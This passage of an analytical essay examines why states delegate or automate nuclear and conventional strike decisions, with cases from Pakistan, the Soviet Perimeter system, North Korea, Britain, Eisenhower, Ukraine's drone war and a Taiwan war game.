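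Pakistan fits the second case. Its army is smaller than India's, much of its population lives near the border, and after the late 1980s it could not count on American help. Since both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998, Pakistan has refused to promise not to use them first. In 2011 it tested Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 kilometres, which could hit Indian tanks soon after they crossed the border. India faces a stronger China, but the Himalayas make a large invasion difficult. India's civilian leaders kept the army away from the weapons for years, and scientists held the warheads separately. Its official doctrine rules out first use.

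The two countries have about the same number of warheads, roughly 170 and 180, so the nuclear balance cannot explain the difference. Narang explains it by the local ratio of their conventional forces and by terrain. This supports the idea that weaker states lack slack, but it also shows how mountains can provide slack.

Narang tests the theory on the histories of China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, checking whether each country's posture changed when the theory predicts. He then uses statistics on international disputes and case studies of crises to examine what the postures achieve, and finds that only asymmetric escalation reliably deters conventional attack. Because the first test covers only six countries, whose arrangements are very secret, it is more an informed reading of history than a proof. Later events count against the finding about deterrence. Narang and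 Sagan (2022), in *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, note that in 2019 India became the first nuclear state to bomb another's undisputed territory when it struck Pakistan. In May 2025 India hit targets much deeper inside Pakistan, including air bases, although its ground forces did not invade.

Planning for early use does not prove that Pakistan has loosened control. Pakistani officials say that the weapons have coded locks and that a National Command Authority, which includes civilian ministers and military chiefs, must approve any use. On paper, the decision involves more people than in the United States, but in practice the army dominates. A constitutional amendment in November 2025 created a new commander of strategic forces, whom the prime minister appoints from the army on the recommendation of its chief.

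In a war, Indian tanks could overrun Pakistan's short-range missiles near the border, so Pakistan would have to give the missile crews the ability to fire early or risk losing the missiles. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that such arrangements can lead to nuclear use even if neither side crosses an established red line. Arceneaux (2021), in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, studied India, Pakistan and Britain and found that the three influences on command systems were a nearby and stronger adversary, domestic threats to the regime, and how independent the armed forces are.

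### How much a state trusts its second strike

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities until 2024, makes a related argument about automation in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). The more a state trusts its second-strike capability, he argues, the less it will risk dangerous automation. A secure state can miss the first signs of an attack and still retaliate. An insecure one may lose its weapons or its leaders before it responds, so speed matters more to it.

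Suppose a state estimates that the chance of a surprise attack is 1 in 1,000 each year. An automated system would guarantee retaliation but create a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of a mistaken launch.

| Chance that an attack would prevent retaliation, without automation | Yearly risk of failing to retaliate, without automation | Yearly risk of a mistaken launch, with automation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (missiles on hidden submarines) | 0.5 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
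| 20% | 2 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| 60% (a few missiles at known bases) | 6 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |

If leaders think the two disasters are equally bad, the state with submarines should refuse the system and the state with exposed missiles should accept it. This argument is simpler than Horowitz's. It leaves out deterrence, which would make automation look better to the exposed state. It also leaves out the deaths a mistaken launch would cause abroad. An insecure state may take risks that mostly fall on others, like the laggard who cuts corners in the race models.

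The idea goes back to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), which predicted that states would find risky autonomy more attractive if they feared losing their ability to launch a second strike. The paper's best example is China. American officials worry more about false alarms, while Chinese officials worry more that their warning systems will miss a real attack. China is investing in AI to help detect an attack.

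In the 2026 article, Horowitz suggests that Russia is interested in uncrewed nuclear bombers and submarines because its conventional forces are weaker than those of the United States, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. He expects that North Korea, or even Pakistan, might also be more tempted by automation than states with reliable second strikes. American officials, by contrast, have been unenthusiastic about it. Horowitz admits that the evidence to assess this empirically does not exist yet, because states have hardly begun to put AI into their nuclear systems.

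Russia is an awkward example for Horowitz's argument. It has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, including submarines and mobile missiles, so its second strike should be among the safest. Its weakness against NATO is in conventional forces. If that explains Russia's interest in automation, the theory must include conventional inferiority as well as confidence in the second strike. Horowitz also expects dictators to like automation because it reduces their dependence on soldiers who might disobey, which could explain Russia's interest without either factor.

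A secure second strike does not always bring tight control. Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to destroy, but their crews need assembled missiles at sea and may be out of contact. India's missile submarine patrols made its second strike more secure, but also required giving more people the physical means to launch it.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, is the closest thing to an automated launch system that any state is known to have built. In the usual account, Soviet commanders would switch it on during a crisis, and sensors for light, radiation, earth tremors and air pressure would then look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If they detected one, the system checked whether it could still reach the General Staff, the military high command. If it could not, and no order to halt arrived within a set time, authority to launch passed to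 duty officers in an underground bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country, transmitting launch orders to the missile silos.

Informed sources disagree about the Soviet dead hand. Horowitz and colleagues report that some former Soviet officials said after the Cold War that the state had studied and perhaps developed one but never put it into service. Others said it was active but did not make clear how automatic it was. Accounts of its set time range from about 15 minutes to an hour. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman concluded that Soviet leaders had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it, and that Perimeter went on duty in early 1985 with people making the final decision. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said publicly that Perimeter still existed and was on duty.

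The Soviet Union was not a weak nuclear power when it built Perimeter. By the mid-1980s it had more warheads than the United States, but its leaders feared for their lives. In late 1983 the United States began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which Soviet planners thought could reach the Moscow area in under ten minutes. A large arsenal is little help if nobody survives to order its use. Perimeter therefore fits Horowitz's argument only if confidence in the second strike includes confidence that the chain of command will survive.

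Perimeter may also have given Soviet leaders more time. According to former officers, it was meant to calm Soviet leaders, not to frighten the Americans, who did not know about it. Leaders who were sure that someone would retaliate after their deaths had less need to launch on an uncertain warning. Such warnings could be false. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. He later put the odds of a real attack at about even. Perimeter may therefore have protected a human decision in peacetime by loosening control over what would happen after a nuclear strike.

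### North Korea's law and Britain's letters

North Korea is the clearest example of a weak state that promises fast retaliation. On 8 September 2022 its parliament passed a law that gives Kim Jong Un sole authority over its nuclear weapons. The law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" under an existing plan if an attack endangers the command system. It also allows nuclear use if the leadership judges that it is about to come under non-nuclear attack. North Korea has perhaps 50 warheads and a much weaker air force than its enemies, and South Korea openly plans to strike its leaders in a war.

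"Automatically" in North Korea's law need not mean that a computer gives the order. Officers with sealed instructions would satisfy the text, and nothing public shows that North Korea has built a machine like Perimeter. The law may be mostly a warning, meant to deter others from killing the leader by announcing what would follow. It does seem to solve Feaver's dilemma for a dictator who fears both a sudden attack and his own generals, because it keeps the generals from using the weapons while he is alive and limits them to his plan after his death.

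Each new British prime minister writes a letter by hand to the commander of each of the four submarines that carry the country's nuclear missiles. The letter stays in a safe on board, and officials destroy it unopened when the prime minister leaves office. If the commander concludes after a series of checks that an attack has destroyed the British state, he opens the letter and follows its instructions. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one of the checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The prime minister's options are thought to include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the commander, and placing the submarine under an ally's command.

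In 2007 the BBC reported that British submarine crews, unlike American ones, could launch their missiles without a code from outside. This is very loose control by a state much weaker than its main nuclear rival, and London could be destroyed with little warning. But British governments also trust their officers, so both of Feaver's influences favour delegation. The letters of last resort also do not make the decision faster. A hidden submarine can wait for hours or days, so its commander has time for checks that a missile crew in Pakistan would not have.

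### Eisenhower's exception

President Dwight Eisenhower's record is the hardest case to square with the idea that stronger states keep tighter central control. In 1957 the United States had about 5,500 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union fewer than 700, and the American economy was at least twice as large as the Soviet one. Yet in May of that year, Eisenhower authorised commanders to use nuclear weapons "when the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or whoever was acting for him. He had given similar authority for air defence in 1956.

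Eisenhower knew that delegating launch authority was risky. According to Feaver and Geers, he told his defence secretary that he had written parts of the instructions himself and wanted the commanders briefed so that they all understood them the same way. Up to seven senior commanders held such authority between his presidency and Gerald Ford's. The practice probably lasted longer, since Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) write in *Out of the Loop* that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances.

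Weakness on the ground in Europe explains part of this. NATO expected the Soviet army to outnumber its forces there. In 1952 its members agreed to raise 96 divisions, but they never came close, and from 1954 its plans assumed early use of nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, General Lauris Norstad, NATO's commander in Europe, had advance authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe. In 1968 President Johnson's advisers proposed changing the standing instructions, which had evidently allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack, so that commanders would respond to one only with conventional weapons.

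Events after the Cold War also support this explanation. The Soviet Union, which was stronger on the ground, had promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first. Russia dropped the promise in 1993, when its army was falling apart, while the United States withdrew most of its short-range nuclear weapons from Europe. These changes affected plans for first use rather than who held the authority to use the weapons, but they show each side relying more on nuclear weapons when it was weaker on the ground.

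Weakness on the ground cannot explain the rest. The nuclear air-defence missiles would have exploded mostly over the United States and Canada, and they had to hit bombers within minutes, so their crews were short of time however strong their country was. Washington was as easy to destroy as any other capital. The 1968 proposals concerned a plan for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing, and the need for such a plan did not depend on the number of tanks in Germany.

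The Americans also tightened control in Europe while they were still outnumbered there. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for nuclear weapons stationed in Europe, partly because allied troops were handling some of them with very few American guards. Eisenhower had worried that defensive nuclear explosions could harm allies' territory without their consent.

The Soviet Union also kept central control of its nuclear weapons in Cuba, where it was heavily outgunned. In 1962 it had about 40,000 troops there, with nuclear weapons for use against an American landing. Historians have found a draft order that would have let the local commander use them if he lost contact with Moscow, but the defence minister never signed it. On 27 October, at the most dangerous point of the crisis, Moscow forbade any nuclear use without its approval. The Soviet leaders apparently feared a nuclear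 war more than the loss of their troops.

A rich state can also choose not to pay for control. Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons partly to hold down defence spending, since matching the Soviet army would have been very expensive. From 1961 the United States kept a command aircraft in the air at all times, so that a general could still pass on orders if the ground headquarters were destroyed. This made the president's authority more likely to survive, but it took money and technology that most nuclear states did not have.

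### Threats that a computer would carry out

So far, fear of losing the ability to retaliate has been the main reason to loosen control. A state, even a strong one, might also automate to make its threats more believable. A threat to start a nuclear war with another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out could be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and one can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. A computer set to launch if the enemy crosses a line works in much the same way, because fear of the consequences would not stop it.

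Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested this in three surveys in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft there. In one version Putin controlled the launch, and in the other an AI system would launch if it detected NATO's attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed that the orders were real.

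| | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 members of Parliament, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No, about 39% either way |
| Did it make people less willing to cross Russia's line? | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by 9 percentage points |
| Did it make an accident seem more likely? | Yes, by 13 percentage points | Yes | Not significantly |

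The members of Parliament, whose views matter most in a real crisis, became more willing to back down even though they didn't think a nuclear strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have been less sure of their estimates, or thought it easier to justify backing down from a machine. With a sample of 117 people, both explanations are guesses. A real government would also find it much harder to learn whether the machine was on.

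*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) lists reasons why a state might automate. It may fear that a more powerful nuclear state will kill its leaders, expect a rapid conventional defeat, or already be losing on the battlefield. These reasons mostly concern the weaker side, since a state that can win with conventional weapons has little need for threats that others would not believe. The theory therefore challenges the link between weakness and loose control less than it first seems to.

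The exception is a strong state that protects distant allies. Charles de Gaulle asked whether the United States would trade New York for Paris, and an American president might want a machine to guarantee that it would. Eisenhower's instructions probably made the promise to defend allies a little more credible, though they were secret. In 2019 two American defence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, called for an American "dead hand", an automated system for nuclear retaliation, but mostly because faster weapons would leave the president too little time to respond.

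Russia now invokes Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, to influence other countries, which the Soviet Union did not do. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, reminded Donald Trump of the system during an argument online, and Trump said he was moving two nuclear submarines in response. If the reminder was meant to make the United States back down, it doesn't seem to have worked.

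### Promises of human control

By late 2026, four of the five nuclear states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises had publicly committed to keeping people in control of nuclear launch.

| State | Public position |
|---|---|
| United States | A 2022 policy review promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions, and Congress backed human control in the defence act for 2025 |
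| Britain | A 2022 policy on military AI promised human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times |
| France | It made a joint commitment with the United States and Britain in a 2022 paper for the treaty's review conference |
| China | In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Russia | It had made no comparable pledge by January 2026, according to Schwartz and Horowitz, and none seems to have followed |

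Russian doctrine gives the president the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that does not rule out a system that acts after his death. The four commitments are legally weak. In August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz still described the understanding between the United States and China as informal. They called for a binding treaty, although they thought checking compliance might be impossible.

The pattern roughly fits Horowitz's argument, because the United States, Britain and France have submarines that should survive a first strike. China fits less well, because it accepted the principle of human control even though Narang and Sagan think it may doubt that its forces would survive an American attack. Its arsenal is growing quickly, from about 600 warheads to perhaps 1,500 by 2035, so it may expect those doubts to fade. Or it may have seen little disadvantage in a promise that nobody can check.

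These promises concern machines and do not rule out predelegation. A human is still in control when a general launches under advance authority, or when a president alone decides within a few minutes based on a computer's warning. Horowitz suggests that states could use AI to help detect missiles and still agree to keep a human in the loop for the launch. He expects states with less secure second strikes to be less willing to sign such an agreement, because an automatic trigger is worth more to them.

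## Can near-peers and weaker states keep a human decision in conventional war?

Officers in Ukraine have to choose between careful approval and speed thousands of times a day, a choice nuclear commanders may never face. LB.ua's *Федоров* (2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said his forces hit 181,000 Russian targets in May 2026. Ukraine has a much smaller population and economy than Russia and is fighting for its survival. If weakness forces states to give up human approval in conventional war, we would expect Ukraine to have given it up early.

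### How jamming cuts off the pilot

The pilot of a first-person-view drone uses two radio signals, one to send commands to the drone and one to receive video from it. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so as the drone approaches a jammer near its target, the noise gets stronger and the pilot's commands get weaker.

Suppose the pilot and the jammer transmit with equal power and the jammer sits on the target, 10 kilometres from the pilot. When the drone has 500 metres to go, the noise reaching it is (9.5 / 0.5)², or about 360 times, stronger than the pilot's commands. Radios that hop between frequencies can tolerate some of this. A radio that works until the noise is 100 times stronger than the commands would lose the link about 900 metres from the target. Hills and trees may block the link sooner, because the drone has to descend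 to strike.

According to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), a summary of a Forbes article, jamming brings down at least half of these drones before they reach the target, so even perfect pilots would hit no more than half the time.

Engineers on both sides have developed two solutions. One is a small computer on the drone. While the link still works, the pilot finds the target in the video and locks on to it. The software then searches each frame for the same shape and steers towards it without a radio link. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a Ukrainian model whose computer takes over for the last 500 metres. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) gives a price of $50 to $100 for one such module.

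The pilot still chooses the target, but slightly earlier. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, and if the link has failed, the pilot can't call it off in that time. A gunner can't call back an artillery shell either, and shells often fly for longer. Under the Pentagon's directive, such a drone is still semi-autonomous.

The other solution is a fibre-optic cable that unrolls behind the drone and carries both signals, so there is no radio link to jam. The pilot keeps control until impact, though the spool adds weight and limits the range, and the cable can snag. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that cable drones now make up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The share in other branches of the forces may be much lower. Russia developed both solutions at once. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield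 AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* suggests that Russian developers hoped cables would give them an advantage before machine vision was ready.

### How much does automatic guidance help?

The most widely quoted figures come from CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Automatic navigation in the last stretch of flight raised drones' success rate from between 10 and 20 percent to between 70 and 80 percent. Units often needed only one or two drones for a task that had taken eight or nine. These figures are consistent, since a drone that hits 12 percent of the time needs about eight attempts per hit.

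The real gain may be smaller. Manufacturers benefit from reporting high figures, and CSIS notes that a success means reaching a "reasonable radius" of the target, not a specific point on it, which matters against a tank with only a few weak spots. Manual pilots may also do better than 10 to 20 percent. According to The Christian Science Monitor, a Ukrainian official told Reuters in July 2024 that most units hit 30 to 50 percent of the time and new pilots as little as 10 percent. In the Forbes article, developers claimed an 80 percent hit rate for AI guidance, but a National Guard commander who had tried it reported mixed results. In The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones*, developers also said that the software's performance varies with weather, visibility and interference.

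In September 2026 the defence ministry and Brave1, the state's defence technology cluster, ran the first large comparison of AI-guided drones under the same conditions. According to *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, each drone flew two kilometres, locked on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle at least 500 metres away and attacked it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of the seven manufacturers passed, which required hitting the vehicle in at least two of three attempts. The test was not very strict, because a drone that hits half the time has an even chance of passing. It also seems to have had no comparison group of drones flown by hand, so it does not show how much the software adds.

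There seems to be no official figure for the share of drones that carry automatic guidance in 2026. Breaking Defense (2025) calculated from the CSIS study that about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine ordered in 2024, or 0.5 percent, definitely had it. The ministry says that the number of hits using AI guidance has grown tenfold since the start of this year, but gives no starting number. If that number was small, these hits could still be a minority. Trench Art, a newsletter about the war, reports that the software spread widely on short-range drones in 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

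### What each government allows

UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that Ukraine's defence ministry rules forbid fully autonomous operation and require a human to verify the target in the final stages. UNITED24 is a Ukrainian government project, so this is close to an official account. But the article also says that Ukraine has no official policy on autonomous weapons, and CSIS found that Ukrainian law does not define the term. Ministry rules are easier to change than laws, and Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that officials have discussed relaxing the ministry's rules with defence companies.

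Someone may already have gone beyond the present rule. In June, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported a test from two years earlier. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut with instructions to attack anything they saw and no radio link. He said operators later inspected the area with other drones and found that the quadcopters had hit two soldiers and a truck. His account is the only public evidence, and it is unclear whether the present rule applied at the time. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that he wants the rules changed and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that needs people only at the last step.

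Russia has opposed any binding international rule on autonomous weapons as premature and unnecessary (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023, *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*). Its delegates have told the UN expert group that people should keep control of such weapons but that each state should decide how. In December 2024 Russia was one of three states to vote against a General Assembly resolution on the subject, which 166 supported. Its practice seems to resemble Ukraine's. The developers of its Tyuvik attack drone say it strikes by itself after an operator has chosen the target (Institute for the Study of War, 2025).

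Russia is the much larger state in this war, yet it has the looser public position on human approval. Either its advantage at the front is too small to create slack, or its government does not want to use slack for approval rules. Evidence from this war alone cannot show which explanation is right.

### Broken links and slow humans

Most autonomy in Ukraine exists because radio links fail, though people often treat it as proof that human decisions have become too slow. One test is whether an army would still want the software if its links were perfect. For most attack drones the main reason for it would disappear, as the spread of cable-controlled drones suggests. A better link does not help if the problem is a person's reaction time.

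| Use | Why the machine takes over | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range attack drone | The radio link fails near the target | Which target to attack, before the link fails |
| Long-range drone | Contact and satellite navigation may fail over hundreds of kilometres | The target or area, before launch |
| Interceptor against attack drones | The target is fast, and jamming and weather interfere | Which drone to attack, and when |
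| Automated gun turret | There is little warning, and soldiers cannot safely stay there | Depends on how the crew sets it |

With long-range drones, a person may make the decision to strike hours before impact. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) describes drones that navigate by comparing the ground below with stored satellite pictures, then switch to automatic control for the final approach. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* said that an operator can guide a drone to the right area and, if the link then fails, the drone searches for the target by itself. In that case, the person has approved a place and a type of target, and the software chooses the particular vehicle.

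Speed matters more in air defence, but time pressure is still mild compared with missile defence at sea. A Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, flies at about 185 kilometres an hour and takes about half an hour to cross 100 kilometres. Even a jet version at 400 kilometres an hour takes 15 minutes. According to ITnews' *Украинские дроны уже автономно сбивают Shahed*, one Ukrainian interceptor system automates 95 percent of the process, from launch to impact, while the operator picks the target and gives the order to strike. Designers have therefore automated the flying, where fractions of a second count, and left the decision, which can take a minute, to a person. Bode and colleagues warn that in many older air defence systems the operator has only a time-limited veto, so the person's part in those may be much smaller.

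The number of strikes does not make approval impossible either. May's 181,000 hits come to about 5,800 a day. If one attempt in three succeeds and an officer spends five minutes on each attempt, approval takes around 1,500 hours a day, or about 180 officers on eight-hour shifts. That is a tiny part of an army with several hundred thousand soldiers. The work is also spread over hundreds of units that each approve their own strikes. Ukraine can do this because the commander of a drone crew usually decides alone, without a lawyer or a higher headquarters.

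Ukraine's shortage of soldiers is a stronger reason to automate. Livingstone's *‘We don’t have infantry’* (2026) describes machines increasingly holding the front because there are too few people to do it, and CSIS calls removing soldiers from direct combat an "existential necessity" for Ukraine. The shortage creates pressure to let one person supervise many drones, which could make human approval the bottleneck after all. In April Fedorov told 24 Kanal (*Федоров розкрив, як ШІ вже воює на фронті*) that he wanted every drone at the front to have machine vision. A pilot handling ten such drones in a simultaneous attack would have to choose ten targets before the links failed, and might well approve them as a group.

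### Strength fades with distance

The United States is far richer than Ukraine, but it might have to fight China near the Chinese coast. The economist Kenneth Boulding explained why distance matters in *Conflict and Defense* (1962). He assumed that a state is strongest at home and loses a certain amount of strength with every kilometre it has to move its forces. He called the rate of decline the loss-of-strength gradient. In the simplest version, a state with strength A at home has

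A − s × d

at a distance d, where s is the gradient. Two rivals are equally strong at the point where their declining strengths meet, and each dominates on its own side of that point.

Suppose a state with a strength of 300 fights one with a strength of 100 that is 10,000 kilometres away across an ocean, and loses 18 for every 1,000 kilometres from home. At the second state's coast, the first has 120 left, so its advantage has shrunk from 3 to 1 to 1.2 to 1. Under Lanchester's square law, it can then slow its fire only by a factor of 1.44 without losing its advantage, instead of 9. If the second state grows to 130, the first loses there even without an approval rule, although it is still more than twice as strong overall. Since the local ratio limits the delay, a state could keep strict approval rules near home but not abroad.

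Bases close to the fight, cheap transport and long-range missiles all flatten the gradient. But bases near the enemy are within range of its missiles. The main American air base near Taiwan is on Okinawa, about 600 kilometres from Taipei, and China has dozens of air bases as close or closer.

The American political scientist Barry Posen argued in *Command of the Commons* (2003) that the United States commands the high seas, space and the air above about 15,000 feet. It can use these "commons" far more than anyone else and can deny them to others. Near an enemy's territory, it enters "contested zones", where even weak opponents have a good chance of doing serious damage. He meant coastal waters, low-altitude airspace, and cities, mountains and jungles. Local forces know the terrain, usually care more about the outcome, have plenty of men of military age, and can buy cheap weapons that work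 well at short range.

Posen wrote mostly about regional opponents such as Serbia and Iraq. China can now also challenge the United States in space and on the open sea out to a thousand kilometres or more from its coast, so its contested zone is much larger than those he described. Boulding's argument leads to the same conclusion but treats strength as a single quantity. Posen's is more useful for approval rules because it explains why the limits differ by place. An American crew at high altitude over a weak country can circle above a house for hours, while the same crew over the Taiwan Strait might be shot down before receiving permission to fire.

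### Three weeks near Taiwan

*The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), by Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham, describes a war game about a Chinese landing on Taiwan in 2026, which they ran 24 times. Players moved ships, aircraft and troops on a map in turns of about three and a half days. Rules based on past battles and engineering estimates determined the losses. They varied their assumptions between runs, including whether Japan let American forces fight from its bases and how soon the United States joined the war.

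In most runs Taiwan, the United States and Japan stopped the invasion, but they typically lost dozens of ships, including two American aircraft carriers, and hundreds of aircraft. An estimated 3,200 Americans died in about three weeks, nearly half as many as in two decades of war in Iraq and Afghanistan. China lost perhaps 10,000 dead and 138 major ships. When Taiwan fought alone, China won.

The United States would therefore have won, but with losses that many governments might not tolerate, so it had very little slack. According to the report, delay in joining the fight would also make the defence harder and increase American casualties. But that means days of delay by a president or Congress. Each turn of the game covered three and a half days, so it could not represent the minutes a lawyer needs to review a strike.

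The losses give some hint that those minutes would matter little. About nine in ten of the aircraft the allies lost were destroyed on the ground by missiles aimed at their bases. Faster permission to fire would have saved few of them, but concrete shelters and more airfields might have saved many. The United States also used up its long-range anti-ship missiles within about a week, while there were still targets left to hit.

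The targets were slow. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and a landing fleet moving at 15 knots would need almost five hours to cross it, so taking ten minutes to approve each salvo would do little harm. Approval could also prevent mistakes, because China has rehearsed using civilian ferries to carry troops, and not every ferry or fishing boat in the strait would be part of the invasion. Missile defence is again the exception, since a ballistic missile from the mainland can reach Taiwan in well under ten minutes.

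### What Washington and Beijing say about speed

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer. It will build and provide autonomous and robotic systems for all the armed services, according to *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Hegseth said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". He may have meant procurement more than approval to fire, since he talked about cheap precision weapons and the need for quantity. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 had already gone further, directing the department to treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than imperfect alignment (AI systems not quite doing what people intend).

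A new command that supplies drones does not change who approves a strike. But the people writing the overdue update of Directive 3000.09 will work in an organisation that has a four-star officer assigned to expand autonomy and no officer of that rank assigned to protect human approval.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that AI-enabled weapons are increasingly essential to military strength. They class drone design as a "tame" technical problem and meaningful human control over AI-assisted command as a "wicked" one, which engineers cannot solve with a fix. A state that managed only the first would have fast weapons and poor control of them.

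Chinese military writers use "intelligentised" to describe war in which AI is used throughout planning, sensing and strikes. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania, an American analyst who reads their work in Chinese, found that some of them expected combat to become too fast for human minds, forcing people to leave many decisions to machines. She thought the Chinese army's tradition of centralised command might make this more appealing, because its leaders often distrust junior officers' judgment and might trust a machine more.

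Other Chinese writers are less confident. In 2024, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on military AI. The writers worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders could not understand or trust. The articles are by researchers and officers, and they do not show what orders a Chinese unit would receive in a war.

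Bode and colleagues report that China gives "qualified" support in the UN talks to a ban on autonomous weapons but defines them narrowly. A 2018 Chinese paper defined them as weapons that have no human control during the whole task, cannot be stopped once started, and have several other extreme features. Almost no real weapon would meet that definition, so China could support the ban and still build nearly any autonomous weapon it wants.

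China's army divides the power to veto decisions among several people to keep the army loyal. Most units have a political commissar of equal rank with the commander, and a Communist Party committee is supposed to decide important matters collectively. In an emergency the commander may act first and report afterwards. The party has kept this system during decades when China was weaker than the United States, presumably because it fears a disloyal army more than a slow one. Near-peers can therefore keep several people involved in decisions when the purpose is political control. If software took over more of the decisions, the party might lose a check on its officers but gain weapons that always follow orders.

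### Why the pressure does not always win

Some states keep people in the decision because they cannot yet build systems good enough to replace them. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) draws on interviews and his own time as an Army aviation officer to study what slows the American military's adoption of AI, with autonomous drones as the case. He finds that these drones still need a lot of work from pilots, and that decades of dominance have left the armed forces with entrenched habits, slow procedures and weak industry. Dominance may thus preserve human approval partly by accident, since a navy that has not lost a major battle in eighty years has had little reason to adopt new systems quickly.

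Steckler expects that a total war against a country like China would remove most, but not all, of these barriers. Drones made without Chinese parts would need suppliers that don't yet exist, and units would have to learn new tactics. This supports the idea that near-peers push states towards speed, but suggests the push comes mostly after war begins. Russia depends on foreign parts too. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* examined 705 components useful for AI from captured Russian drones and found that more than half came from companies headquartered in the United States. Export controls might therefore slow automation more than any approval rule.

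Weak states also have reason for caution because errors can hurt them badly. On 8 January 2020 Iran fired missiles at American bases in Iraq and expected the United States to hit back. A few hours later, an Iranian air defence unit near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people on board. Iranian investigators reported that the crew had not realigned its radar after moving, so the airliner seemed to come from the wrong direction. The operator tried to get approval, but his message did not reach the command centre, and he fired without it. Iran was under the kind of pressure that should make a weak state drop human approval, but firing without approval killed mostly Iranian citizens and Canadian residents, and protests against the government followed within days.

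Ukrainian officers have similar worries. The expert UNN interviewed said that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own might go wrong on the way and threaten friendly forces or civilians. Near the front, where both armies drive some of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, software that recognises a type of tank cannot always distinguish Ukrainian tanks from Russian ones.

### When missiles are scarce

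Checking for decoys saves missiles, which poor states have the fewest of, but it also gives real targets time to leave. Suppose a battery detects 100 possible targets a day, half of them decoys. If a check identifies every decoy but takes so long that 40 percent of the real targets leave, 30 real targets remain when the check ends.

| Missiles available per day | Hits if the battery fires at everything | Hits if it checks first |
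|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 30 |
| 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 | 50 | 30 |

With N targets, of which a share ℓ leave during the check, checking gives more hits as long as the battery has fewer than

N × (1 − ℓ)

missiles, or 60 in the example. The share of decoys changes the size of the gain but not this limit. So a state with few missiles should check, and one with plenty should shoot, if hits are all it cares about. This is the reverse of the usual claim that only the rich can afford careful approval.

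Ukraine gives some evidence for the argument. In February 2023 the Washington Post reported that Ukrainian forces used coordinates supplied or confirmed by the United States for most strikes with American precision rockets. An American official told the newspaper that this help was meant to ensure accuracy and conserve limited ammunition. *AI implementation and booby traps* reports that Russia sends cheap decoys along with its attack drones to overwhelm air defences. A crew with few interceptors, each costing millions of dollars, has good reason to check a target before firing.

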